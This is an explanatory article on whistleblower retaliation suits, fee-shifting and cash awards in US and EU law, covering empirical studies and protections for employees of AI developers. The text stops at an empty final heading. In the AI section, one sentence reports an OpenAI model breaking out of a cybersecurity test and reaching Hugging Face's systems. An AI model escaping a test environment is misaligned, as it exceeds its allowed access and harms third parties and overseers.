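# Retaliation suits, fee-shifting and cash awards in whistleblower law: their effect on reports to regulators, and what this means for AI developers

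## How whistleblower laws protect, pay and count reports

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former employee, who discloses an organisation's wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Regulators need whistleblowers because much of the evidence of fraud or hidden danger is in files and conversations that inspectors never see. But employees who report can lose their jobs or careers, and legislators, above all in the United States, have tried to offset that risk with three private incentives. A retaliation suit is a claim, in court or before an agency, by an employee whose employer dismissed or otherwise punished them for reporting. Fee-shifting makes a losing employer pay the winning employee's legal fees. An award, or bounty, is money the government pays a whistleblower, usually a percentage of what it collects from the wrongdoer.

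The United States adopted these incentives one law at a time. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because it was concerned that suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, and overhauled it in 1986 after abuses in defence contracting (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, 2021). The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects workers who complain about hazards at work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act set up an award programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Legislators have recently begun to write protections for employees of AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Awards have spread less widely than protection against retaliation. *Whither Whistleblowing*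 (Engstrom, 2014) found them largely confined to fraud in procurement, tax and securities, despite many proposals to use them in other areas, including workplace safety and pollution.

### Retaliation suits

A retaliation suit's value to an employee depends on who may sue, how soon, and what the employee has to prove. The two laws that pay awards also offer the most direct route to court. Under the False Claims Act, an employee may sue in federal court within three years of the retaliation. An employee who wins gets the job back with seniority intact, compensation for special damages, and twice the back pay, meaning the earnings lost between the retaliation and the judgment. People who report to the SEC can also go straight to federal court and recover double back pay. They have longer to sue, either six years from the retaliation or three years from when they knew, or should have known,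 the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

An employee who relies on Sarbanes-Oxley must first complain to the Labor Department, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles complaints under more than twenty federal whistleblower laws. According to the statutory text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the employee has 180 days to complain. If the department then takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee may start over in federal court before a jury. The law awards back pay without multiplying it. Employers also cannot contract out of the law, so a clause in an employment contract that sends these disputes to private arbitration has no force.

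Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is much weaker. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)* gives an employee 30 days to complain and lets only the Secretary of Labor sue the employer. If the Labor Department dismisses the complaint, the employee has 15 days to ask OSHA for an internal review. The remedies are generous and include punitive damages, but an employee can get them only if government lawyers choose to bring the case.

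The burden of proof matters as much as the route. Trevor Murray, the plaintiff in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024), was a research strategist at the securities firm UBS and had to certify that his research reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew them, and UBS fired him shortly afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee has to show only that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

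OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)* gives the standard for section 11(c) as "but-for" causation, meaning that the punishment would not have happened without the report. Suppose a company lays off an employee with middling reviews a month after she complained. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, her complaint need only have played some part in the layoff, and the company carries the heavier burden. Under section 11(c), the government has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

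None of this helps an employee unless the report is a protected disclosure, meaning one whose content and recipient are covered by the statute. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of certain federal frauds, breaches of SEC rules and fraud against shareholders. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the violation occurred, and can report it to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The last option covers internal reports, which are concerns raised with a manager, compliance office or board before, or instead of, going to a regulator. The SEC programme is narrower about recipients, because Congress defined a whistleblower under it as someone who provides information to the Commission. Section 11(c) covers complaints to management as well as to agencies, but only about safety or health at work.

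### Who pays the lawyer

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyer, so an employee with a strong claim for a year's wages might spend most of that money on legal fees. Congress made an exception for retaliation suits under the False Claims Act, the SEC programme and Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who wins recovers reasonable legal fees from the employer on top of back pay, and one who loses does not owe the employer's fees under these provisions. Section 11(c) has no equivalent because it does not let employees bring their own suits.

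The False Claims Act also shifts fees in the fraud case itself. A defendant who loses pays the whistleblower's lawyers in addition to the damages from which the award comes. A whistleblower who loses may have to pay the defendant's lawyers, but only if the whistleblower pursued the case without the government and the court finds the claim clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought primarily to harass. Nobody reimburses the cost of preparing a tip to the SEC. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous must still have a lawyer to claim an award, so the lawyer is usually paid out of the award, if there is one.

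### Two ways to earn an award

Award programmes come in two forms, which differ in who controls the case. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. In a tip programme, a person sends information to an agency, which alone decides whether to act on it.

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower starts a qui tam suit by filing a complaint under seal, so the court and the government know of it but the defendant does not. The whistleblower also gives the government substantially all the material evidence. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate and can ask for extensions, and Dey and colleagues report that most cases stay sealed for about two years. The department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit. It has said that it intervenes in about a quarter of cases. If it does, the whistleblower receives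 15 to 25% of the proceeds, or $1.5 million to $2.5 million of a $10 million settlement. If it declines, the whistleblower may pursue the suit alone and receive 25 to 30% of any proceeds.

Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that suits whistleblowers pursued after the government declined to join accounted for more than $2.2 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act that year. The government can still have a suit dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, but the whistleblower must first have the chance of a hearing. To screen out people who add little, the law bars a second whistleblower from suing on the same facts while the first case is pending, and a court must normally dismiss a suit that repeats public allegations unless the whistleblower is an original source. A court can reduce the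 share of a whistleblower who planned the fraud, and one who is convicted for a part in it gets nothing.

Whistleblowers may be paid long after they report. The law firm Phelps Dunbar puts their shares in fiscal 2025 at $330 million, on qui tam recoveries of $5.34 billion. That is about 6%, well below the statutory minimum of 15%, probably in part because the year's total includes more than $2.8 billion in judgments that Covington notes are still on appeal.

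The qui tam suit also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024, a Florida district court held that private people who sue for the government exercise powers reserved for properly appointed officers. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning on September 1, 2026, but sent the case back for a ruling on two other constitutional objections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts.

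To qualify for an SEC award, a whistleblower must volunteer original information, which has to come from the person's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the Commission. If the information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30% of the money it collects, from a fund financed by violators' payments. The Commission chooses the percentage, and a whistleblower cannot appeal against a figure inside that range. Because the award is a share of what the SEC collects, a whistleblower can win one and receive no money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators significant time and won an award, but received no payment because the agency had collected nothing by the time of the order. If the SEC never opens a case, the whistleblower cannot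 sue in its place.

| Law | Award | Route for a retaliation claim | Deadline | Back pay | Employer pays winner's legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | Straight to federal court | 3 years | Double | Yes |
| SEC programme | 10–30% of sanctions collected, where these exceed $1 million | Straight to federal court | 6 years, or 3 from discovery; at most 10 | Double | Yes |
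| Sarbanes-Oxley | None | Labor Department, then court if no final decision in 180 days | 180 days | Single | Yes |
| Section 11(c) | None | Labor Department, which alone may sue | 30 days | Single | No private suit |

### A rule for the employee's decision

Engstrom describes whistleblowers as gambling the personal and professional cost of reporting against a possible payout. A simple inequality makes the gamble explicit. An employee reports when

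m + qA > p(L − sR + K)

On the left, m is the value the employee places on seeing the matter addressed, q is the chance of an award, and A is the size of the award. On the right, p is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss it would cause. s is the chance that the employee recovers some of that loss in a retaliation suit, R is the amount recovered, and K is the legal cost left to the employee.

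As an invented example, let p = 0.5, L = $400,000, s = 0.2, R = $400,000 and K = $40,000. The expected cost of reporting is then 0.5 × ($400,000 − $80,000 + $40,000), or $180,000. Full fee-shifting (K = 0) lowers it to $160,000. For an employee who cares only about money (m = 0), a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million award is worth $100,000, which doesn't cover the cost in either case. A one-in-five chance is worth $200,000, which covers it in both. An employee who values a remedy at more than $180,000 would report without an award.

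Setting K to zero overstates the benefit of fee-shifting, because the employer pays the employee's legal fees only if the employee wins. With s = 0.2, an employee who hires a lawyer for $40,000 still expects to pay $32,000 of it on average, and the cost of reporting falls only from $180,000 to $176,000. Fee-shifting has its full effect when a lawyer takes the case without charge in the hope of collecting from the employer. Lawyers are more willing to do this for strong claims.

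Changing other terms in the formula can matter more. Double back pay roughly doubles R when lost wages make up most of the claim, which cuts the original cost to $140,000. If fear of suits made employers less likely to retaliate and p fell to 0.25, the original cost would halve to $90,000, and the one-in-ten chance of $1 million would be enough to offset it.

Real values are hard to estimate. In the court filings that Dey and colleagues examined, employees reported dismissal in more than a third of cases and no retaliation in only 21%. These employees were already suing, so their accounts probably overstate the risk for employees in general. The same researchers put the expected award under the False Claims Act at about $140,000, which is below both of the invented costs. As for s, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019) point out in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* that courts often struggle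 to establish that a report caused the punishment, since employers tend to argue that the employee was disgruntled or performing badly. They therefore see awards as compensation for harm that retaliation suits leave uncompensated.

The rule is a simplification. It treats a small chance of a large sum as worth its average payout, although someone with a mortgage may not value it that way, and it leaves out the years that can pass before any money arrives. It also treats m as fixed, but an offer of money might change how an employee feels about reporting.

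### Why counts of reports mislead

The inequality describes one employee's choice, but researchers and agencies see only the combined result of many such choices. They measure the volume of reports, meaning how many reach a regulator in a given period, and their quality, meaning how often they prove true, new and useful. Investigations, violations found, interventions, settlements and sanctions serve as indicators of quality.

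Reports are easy to count, but the total is hard to interpret because it equals the number of violations multiplied by the fraction that people report. Suppose 1,000 violations occur each year and employees report 10% of them, so the regulator receives 100 reports. A new law then doubles the reporting rate to 20%, and companies, now more afraid of exposure, commit only 400 violations. The regulator receives 80 reports, fewer than before, even though the law raised the reporting rate and reduced wrongdoing. In practice, both the number of violations and the reporting rate are unknown, because wrongdoing that no one reports or detects doesn't appear in the figures.

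For this reason, Spagnolo and Nyreröd treat evidence about reports separately from evidence about deterrence. They review a study by Amir and colleagues of a hotline offering rewards, which Israel's tax authority launched in February 2013. The authority processed only around 250 events that year and paid two rewards. Yet tax collections rose significantly in sectors with a high risk of avoidance, and the researchers credited deterrence. A large media campaign accompanied the launch, so the rise cannot be attributed to the rewards alone.

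Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in the SEC's latest annual figures. Qui tam suits take more effort to file, but their number is also hard to interpret. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before. By Covington's reading of the statistics, nearly two thirds of the new suits concerned neither health care nor defence, the traditional mainstays. More fraud, bolder employees and lawyers trying new kinds of claim could each cause such an increase. The figures also leave out internal reports when the company fixes the problem and nobody goes to the authorities, a limitation Dey and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

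Indicators of quality also have weaknesses. Researchers often treat intervention as a sign of merit, since the Justice Department has seen the evidence and chosen to assign lawyers to the case. But the department also has a limited budget and a reputation to protect. Engstrom warns that such an agency may favour prominent cases and easy wins and neglect those in between, and the $2.2 billion recovered in declined suits suggests that a declined suit is not necessarily worthless. Settlement is a somewhat firmer sign, although a company may settle a doubtful claim to avoid the expense of a trial. Fewer than 30% of the suits in Dey and colleagues' data settled, which they read as a sign that most lacked merit or sufficiently strong evidence. Dollar amounts are the most erratic measure, since six cases produced nearly 60% of the fiscal 2025 total.

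An agency with a fixed budget that receives more tips must ignore some or spend less time on each. Engstrom argues that if its judgement suffers enough, punishment becomes less certain and the extra whistleblowing weakens deterrence. He calls the assumption behind this plausible but by no means ironclad, and whether it holds depends on how quickly staff can discard bad tips.

Many studies use difference-in-differences to separate a law's effect from other changes over time. This method compares the change in places where a rule changed with the change over the same period in places where it did not. If suits rise by 15% where the rule changed and 5% elsewhere, researchers attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the rule, assuming that suits would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups. Dey and colleagues apply this method to three federal appeals-court rulings that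 raised the likely payoff from a qui tam suit in only some parts of the country.

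## Four views on what makes employees report

Lawyers, economists, regulators and AI researchers disagree about how the law should change what employees stand to gain or lose by reporting. Some would pay employees an award for reporting, while others would make retaliation less likely and less harmful. Business groups and some regulators believe that paying for reports does more harm than good. A newer group, which includes people who have worked at AI developers, argues that suits and awards will not help much until the law covers the dangers that AI employees want to report.

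### Awards, because protection only restores what was lost

Stephen Kohn, an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, starts from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which executives weigh the profit from breaking the law against the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment. The victims of fraud often never learn of it, so the chance of getting caught stays low unless an insider talks. In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, Kohn applies the same reasoning to the insider. He argues that most potential whistleblowers are "rational economic actors", so the law has to make reporting a sensible financial choice. A few people will speak out on principle whatever the consequences, but a government that relies on them alone will miss most fraud.

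Kohn favours percentage awards because they give the whistleblower and the government the same interest. Better evidence makes a stronger case, which brings a larger sanction and so a larger award. An award with no upper limit can also tempt senior executives, who know the most about a fraud. The National Whistleblower Center (2018), an advocacy group that Kohn then led, made this case in a letter to the European Union, which was drafting a law to protect whistleblowers. Without awards, the group wrote, "the vast majority of corrupt activities will remain undetected". Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, also signed the letter. The US tax authority had paid him $104 million for exposing the bank's services to American tax evaders.

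In *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), the economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo focus on the limits of protection. At best, a successful retaliation suit leaves the employee roughly where they started. Perfect protection brings the right-hand side of the inequality above to zero, so someone who places no value on a remedy still has nothing to gain by reporting. Double back pay can leave an employee better off, but only if the employer retaliates and the employee wins in court. Nyreröd and Spagnolo think that real laws fall well short of perfect protection, and that most whistleblowers are still "forced to be saints".

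They also argue that the size of the award matters. The worse the wrongdoing, the more a company stands to gain by buying an employee's silence or threatening their career. A percentage award grows with the wrongdoing. A small flat payment may attract people who know little and risk little, while those with the best evidence stay quiet.

FREE Policy Briefs' *Whistleblower Protections but no Rewards* (2018) similarly argues that a protection law poorly compensates senior employees for the salary and position they put at risk. It gives the example of Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who ordered his security team to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The search included a request for video footage of the person who had bought the postage for the whistleblower's letter. UK regulators fined Staley £642,000, a small fraction of his pay that year, even though the UK's whistleblower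 protections are among the most highly rated in Europe.

These advocates do not want awards everywhere. Nyreröd and Spagnolo accept that it might have been unwise to include awards in a European law covering many fields and legal traditions. FREE Policy Briefs advises countries with weak institutions to avoid large awards, because incompetent or corrupt officials could do more harm than good with them.

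### Protection without payment

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, instead treats fear as the obstacle to reporting. According to its preamble, people who know of wrongdoing at work often keep quiet "for fear of retaliation". On this view, the law should make reporting safe. The preamble treats reporting as an exercise of free expression, and justifies special protection by the employee's economic dependence on the employer. Employees who report are then exercising a right rather than selling information, so the law need not set a price. The Directive does not require awards, and it does not cover registered informants who report to the authorities for payment.

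The EU Whistleblower Directive offers strong legal remedies instead of cash awards. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. This is easier for the employee than even the contributing-factor rule under Sarbanes-Oxley. The preamble calls for full compensation, including future earnings, legal costs and pain and suffering, and for interim orders that stop a dismissal before it ruins the employee. A confidentiality agreement cannot block a report that is necessary to reveal a breach. An employee who has reasonable grounds to believe their report is true is protected even if they make it out of spite.

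The drafters also anticipated ways protection can fail. If the law let large companies pay compensation instead of reinstating whistleblowers, they might routinely pay to get rid of them. An employee who will recover legal fees at the end of a case may be unable to pay them at the start, especially if unemployed and blacklisted. The preamble therefore suggests financial support for people in serious need. Employees face the same problem with upfront fees under American fee-shifting.

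The European Commission, which proposed the law, calls strong protection against retaliation "essential to encourage reporting". Congress also relied on protection alone in Sarbanes-Oxley and section 11(c).

British regulators share the preference for protection but rely more on companies' own procedures. In 2018 Kohn pressed the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, to reconsider its opposition to awards. Its chief executive, Sam Woods (2018), replied that its whistleblowing rules aimed to make staff feel able to speak up anonymously and without fear, and that their success "should not be measured by reference to the size of financial penalties". To that end, the authority makes a non-executive director at each firm, usually the chair of the board or audit committee, accountable for protecting whistleblowers. Woods added that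 Public Concern at Work, a charity representing British whistleblowers, did not recommend awards either.

### The case against paying

In *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*, the lawyers Hutt and Dolinsky (2011) argue that the False Claims Act "systematically overpays" whistleblowers and their lawyers. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include potential defendants in qui tam suits. They open with a former pharmaceutical employee who received $96 million in 2010 and said she had acted out of concern for patients. They ask why the government paid her so much if money did not motivate her.

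Hutt and Dolinsky would keep awards but cap them at $15 million. They accept that reporting can end a career, and that even people with good motives may need some payment before they will sue. They chose $15 million because they think a mid-career executive or professional should be able to keep the same standard of living without ever working again. They estimate that the cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years.

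A $15 million cap would not affect most whistleblowers. In suits that the government joins, it would apply only to recoveries above $60 million to $100 million, depending on the whistleblower's percentage. But those are the cases in which Kohn most wants to attract senior insiders. The award is also uncertain, and a one-in-ten chance of winning $15 million is worth $1.5 million on average. Whistleblowers' own accounts don't settle how much money motivates them, because few people would readily say that they did it for the money.

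Hutt and Dolinsky also complain that most qui tam suits recover nothing, while the occasional huge payout gives lawyers a strong reason to seek out potential whistleblowers. They object, too, that employees can ignore the reporting procedures in their company's compliance programme and go straight to court. They would limit the award to 10% of the recovery for anyone who had not first reported internally. If the company had already disclosed the facts to the government, they would bar the suit or apply the same limit.

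Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, went further and rejected awards. A parliamentary commission on banking had asked for research into the American programmes, so officials visited US agencies and lawyers in 2013, and one employee worked temporarily at the SEC. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the regulators concluded that awards were unlikely to bring them more or better disclosures.

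The regulators worried about opportunists who would pass on rumours and damage innocent people's reputations. They also thought some traders might lure others into an insider-dealing scheme to report it. In a criminal trial, the court might doubt a witness who stood to profit from a conviction. Financial firms and their approved staff already have a duty to be open with regulators, so an award would pay well-off people for doing what the rules require. Award programmes are also expensive to administer and generate large legal fees. And money from a regulator could weaken firms' internal channels, which the authorities were then pressing firms to improve.

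The two regulators' most persuasive argument was that awards leave out most whistleblowers. Fewer than 1% of the whistleblowing cases they handled led to a financial penalty, and most led to closer supervision or other action short of enforcement. A programme that pays a share of penalties offers nothing to almost all of these whistleblowers. The regulators reported that whistleblowers wanted better protection for all of them and not "large payments to a tiny minority".

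The note's conclusion was stronger than its evidence. The regulators found "as yet no empirical evidence" that awards increased the number or quality of disclosures, and concluded that awards would not encourage whistleblowing. At the time, the American financial regulators had paid only a handful of awards under the 2010 law. The British regulators also pointed out that whistleblowing cases at the Financial Conduct Authority had risen by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without any awards, but those figures are only counts of cases. British opinion has since shifted somewhat, and in 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office said that the UK should pay whistleblowers.

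Supporters of awards have replied to most of these objections. Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that lawyers screen out weak claims, because many work for around 30% of the award and earn nothing if the case fails. They suggest rewarding the first cartel member to report and calling a second, who receives leniency but no money, to testify, so that the case doesn't rely on a paid witness. Some critics fear that employees will let a fraud grow until it is large enough to earn an award, but Nyreröd and Spagnolo answer that anyone who waits may lose the money to a colleague who reports first. They also question whether internal channels deserve so much deference, since Wells Fargo had received 700 complaints about staff gaming its sales incentives before its fake-accounts scandal became widely known.

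False reports are a harder problem. FREE Policy Briefs cites penalties for perjury and defamation, and a theoretical model by Buccirossi and colleagues. In the model, false reports do not undermine awards as long as courts are accurate enough and punish lying severely. If courts often make mistakes, large awards may be a bad idea.

### For AI, what employees may report comes first

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments.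 Employees could supply some of it, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Hilton and colleagues write that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worry the group are not yet regulated.

The inequality shows why they put scope first. If a report falls outside the statute, the employee has no retaliation suit, so s and K are both zero. If nobody has broken a rule, the government has no penalty to share, so qA is also zero. When both are true, the employee reports only if m > pL. With the invented figures used earlier, a 50% chance of losing $400,000, the employee would have to value a remedy at more than $200,000. Doubling back pay or raising the award percentage would not change that threshold.

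The signatories addressed their demands to companies and did not ask for awards. They wanted companies to stop using contracts or employees' vested equity to silence criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. They agreed that employees should try an adequate anonymous process before going public once one existed, but should remain free to warn the public directly until then.

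Later advocates have turned to legislation. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) cited the signatories' fears when it opposed any federal law that would override state rules on AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support a bill that would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. For decades, federal law has used this standard to protect government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

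The EU's Directive covers breaches that have not happened but are very likely to, and conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. The employee still has to connect the danger to a rule in one of the fields the Directive lists. A standard based on danger would remove that requirement, but courts would have to decide how serious and how definite a danger must be. Regulators might also receive warnings about conduct they have no power to stop. Protecting more kinds of reports would not pay an employee's lawyer or replace a lost salary, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether to allow suits and awards.

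### Common ground and disputed points

Despite their rhetoric, all four camps accept that insiders have information authorities need and that reporting can damage a career. Nyreröd and Spagnolo consider protection "of utmost importance" even though they doubt that it is enough, and Hutt and Dolinsky accept the need for some payment. No camp defends knowingly false reports or objects to internal reporting that works. The National Whistleblower Center opposed a draft of the Directive because it would have made most employees report internally first, and the final text only encourages this.

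A single statute can also combine several of these ideas, as the SEC programme does with its awards and retaliation suits. The remaining disagreements are mostly about how employees, lawyers, companies and agencies respond to the incentives:

- Do retaliation suits raise reporting? The EU expects protection to do so by reducing fear, while Nyreröd and Spagnolo doubt that courts compensate enough whistleblowers to make much difference.
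- Do legal fees and lawyers filter claims or inflate them? A lawyer who is paid only for winning has a reason to reject weak cases, but also a reason to go looking for new ones.
- Do awards bring more cases, and sounder ones? Kohn expects both. The UK regulators expected neither, and Hutt and Dolinsky believe that much smaller maximum awards would work as well.
- Can agencies handle the tips? More reports help only if staff can find the good ones at a reasonable cost.
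- Do payments displace internal reports? Critics expect employees to bypass their companies, and some also fear that money weakens the moral motive to report.
- Do the answers hold for AI employees? Legislators designed awards mainly for fraud, where there is a broken rule and money to recover, and a warning about a dangerous model may involve neither.

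## Does a right to sue over retaliation bring more reports?

A direct test would give some employees a right to sue over retaliation, withhold it from others, and compare how many true reports each group sent to regulators. The best field evidence is less direct. Economists measured workplace injuries, but not reports, after state courts began to let fired employees sue. Other researchers counted complaints to a regulator, but they studied the effect of higher state unemployment benefits, not of a new right to sue.

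### Injuries fell after courts allowed suits

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, study the public policy exception, which judges created state by state. It lets employees sue an employer that fires them for following public policy or refusing to violate it.

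Johnson and colleagues trace the exception's history in the study's 2022 version. California adopted it in 1959, after an employer fired a worker who refused to testify falsely. In 1973 an Indiana court extended it to Dorothy Frampton, who had lost her job after claiming workers' compensation, the insurance that employers buy to cover injuries at work. An Illinois court applied it to whistleblowing in 1981, in the case of Ray Palmateer, who alleged that his employer of 16 years had fired him for giving the police information about another employee. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Employees in other states could have no claim. In 1991 an Alabama court rejected a claim by an employee who had lost their job after reporting hazardous conditions to OSHA, saying that such protection was a matter for legislators.

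Employers had reason to take the exception seriously because a claim under it is a tort, or civil wrong. The employee can therefore seek punitive damages, which can be very large, as well as compensation for lost earnings.

The researchers applied difference-in-differences to states' injury rates. In its simplest form, their model is

ln(injuries per worker) = β × exception + state effects + year effects

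The state effects account for lasting differences between states, and the year effects for national trends. The coefficient β was −0.137, which means 12.8% fewer injuries per worker, since e^(−0.137) − 1 = −0.128. Stricter models, which compared states only with others in their region and let each state follow its own trend, gave similar but less precise estimates. Johnson and colleagues put the overall effect at 11–13%.

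They measured serious injuries by counting the inspections OSHA must carry out after a death or an accident that hospitalizes three or more workers. A separate count of workplace deaths, from the National Safety Council, produced almost the same result. Injury rates in the adopting states had not been falling unusually fast beforehand. They dropped a little in the year of adoption and further in the next, then stayed lower for at least five years.

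Safer states do not seem to have been more likely to adopt the exception. A court can create it only when a suitable case arises, and earlier research found that neither economic nor political conditions predicted when a state would adopt it. Deaths outside work did not fall after adoption, so a general improvement in safety is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also assigned adoption dates to states at random 10,000 times, and only 106 of these assignments produced an effect as large as the real one.

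The researchers estimate that the spread of the exception accounts for about 14% of the national decline in the rate of fatal workplace injuries between 1980 and 1994. That rate fell by 41%, from 7.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 workers, while the share of employment in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points, from 39% to 84%. The median estimate from the data on deaths is a 12.4% reduction where the exception applies. Applied to 45% of employment, that is a 5.6% reduction nationally, or about 14% of the 41% decline.

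Some evidence suggests that employers made workplaces safer. OSHA scores each violation by how badly and how probably it could hurt someone. In routine inspections, which are not prompted by recent accidents, total scores outside construction fell by 13.5% after a state adopted the exception. But that figure comes from the strictest model, and the simplest one shows almost no change.

Unions made a large difference. In the simplest model, injuries fell by about 20% in unionised workplaces. Estimates for workplaces without a union ranged from a 12% fall to almost nothing, and most were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Johnson and colleagues think this is because unions tell members about their rights and help them to file claims. Employees often do not know that a regulator has a whistleblowing programme, as Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases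 on Employee Whistleblowing*. Far fewer Americans belong to unions now than in the 1980s, so the same legal change might achieve less today.

State legislatures passed their own protections during this period. Thirty-five states have laws against firing whistleblowers, but about half of these laws offer only reinstatement and back pay. The estimated effect of the whistleblower laws on injuries was usually smaller than the exception's and varied more with the choice of model. Similar laws for employees who claim workers' compensation had no measurable effect on average.

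Johnson and colleagues conclude that statutes improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties. Their detailed results support a weaker claim. In the simplest comparison, whistleblower statutes with punitive damages cut injuries by 13.2%, but those without them still cut injuries by 7.8%. In the most demanding test, the statutes without punitive damages appeared to reduce injuries more. The researchers advise against reading much into that reversal because only two states, New Jersey and Montana, adopted statutes with punitive damages during the study period. The small number also weakens the evidence for the original pattern. The contrast was sharper for workers' compensation laws, where those with punitive damages cut injuries by 7.9% and those without had no detectable effect, although this difference also faded in stricter tests.

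All of these results measure injuries, so they don't show whether reports increased. Employees in states with the exception may have sent OSHA more complaints, or fewer because there were fewer hazards. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with whistleblowing, since the exception also protects injured employees who claim workers' compensation. Most employers pay higher premiums after such claims, which gives them a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody contacts a regulator.

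### Complaints rose when dismissal cost less

*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) measures complaints directly, using large increases in unemployment insurance, which pays people a temporary income after they lose a job. In the inequality introduced earlier, a higher benefit reduces L, the loss that retaliation would cause. If fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, more of them should complain when benefits go up.

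Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that higher unemployment benefits led employees to file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This pattern fits the idea that fear of retaliation deters reports, because employees who already felt safe had less reason to respond.

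Violations and penalties rose as well, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. Generous benefits might also encourage frivolous complaints, since a dismissed employee would have less to lose. The researchers say they ruled out the possibility that higher benefits increased complaints by making misconduct itself more common.

A seminar abstract, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that an anti-retaliation law that eliminated all job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. This extrapolates from changes in benefits to a law that no country has. The figure is better read as a rough ceiling on what protection against dismissal could achieve among similar employees than as a forecast of what a right to sue would achieve.

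An employee can collect unemployment insurance without proving why the employer fired them or paying a lawyer, while a retaliation suit may take years and bring nothing. But unemployment insurance replaces only part of a salary for a limited time, and a successful suit can restore the job and all the back pay. A right to sue may also discourage employers from retaliating, which unemployment insurance is not designed to do.

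Evidence on sexual harassment supports the same conclusion. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines charges that employees filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. Dahl and Knepper suspected that employers keep victims quiet through the threat of being fired. After the Great Recession, North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by 50%, which made that threat more serious. The share of charges that the agency judged to have merit then rose by more than 30%. Dahl and Knepper infer that employees with less clear-cut cases had stopped coming forward.

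This finding makes merit rates harder to use as a measure of quality. Suppose that 100 employees file charges and 40 have merit. If reporting becomes safer and 150 file, of which 54 have merit, the merit rate drops from 40% to 36%, but the agency learns of 14 more valid cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on the resources needed to examine the 36 additional charges without merit.

### The step that neither study measures

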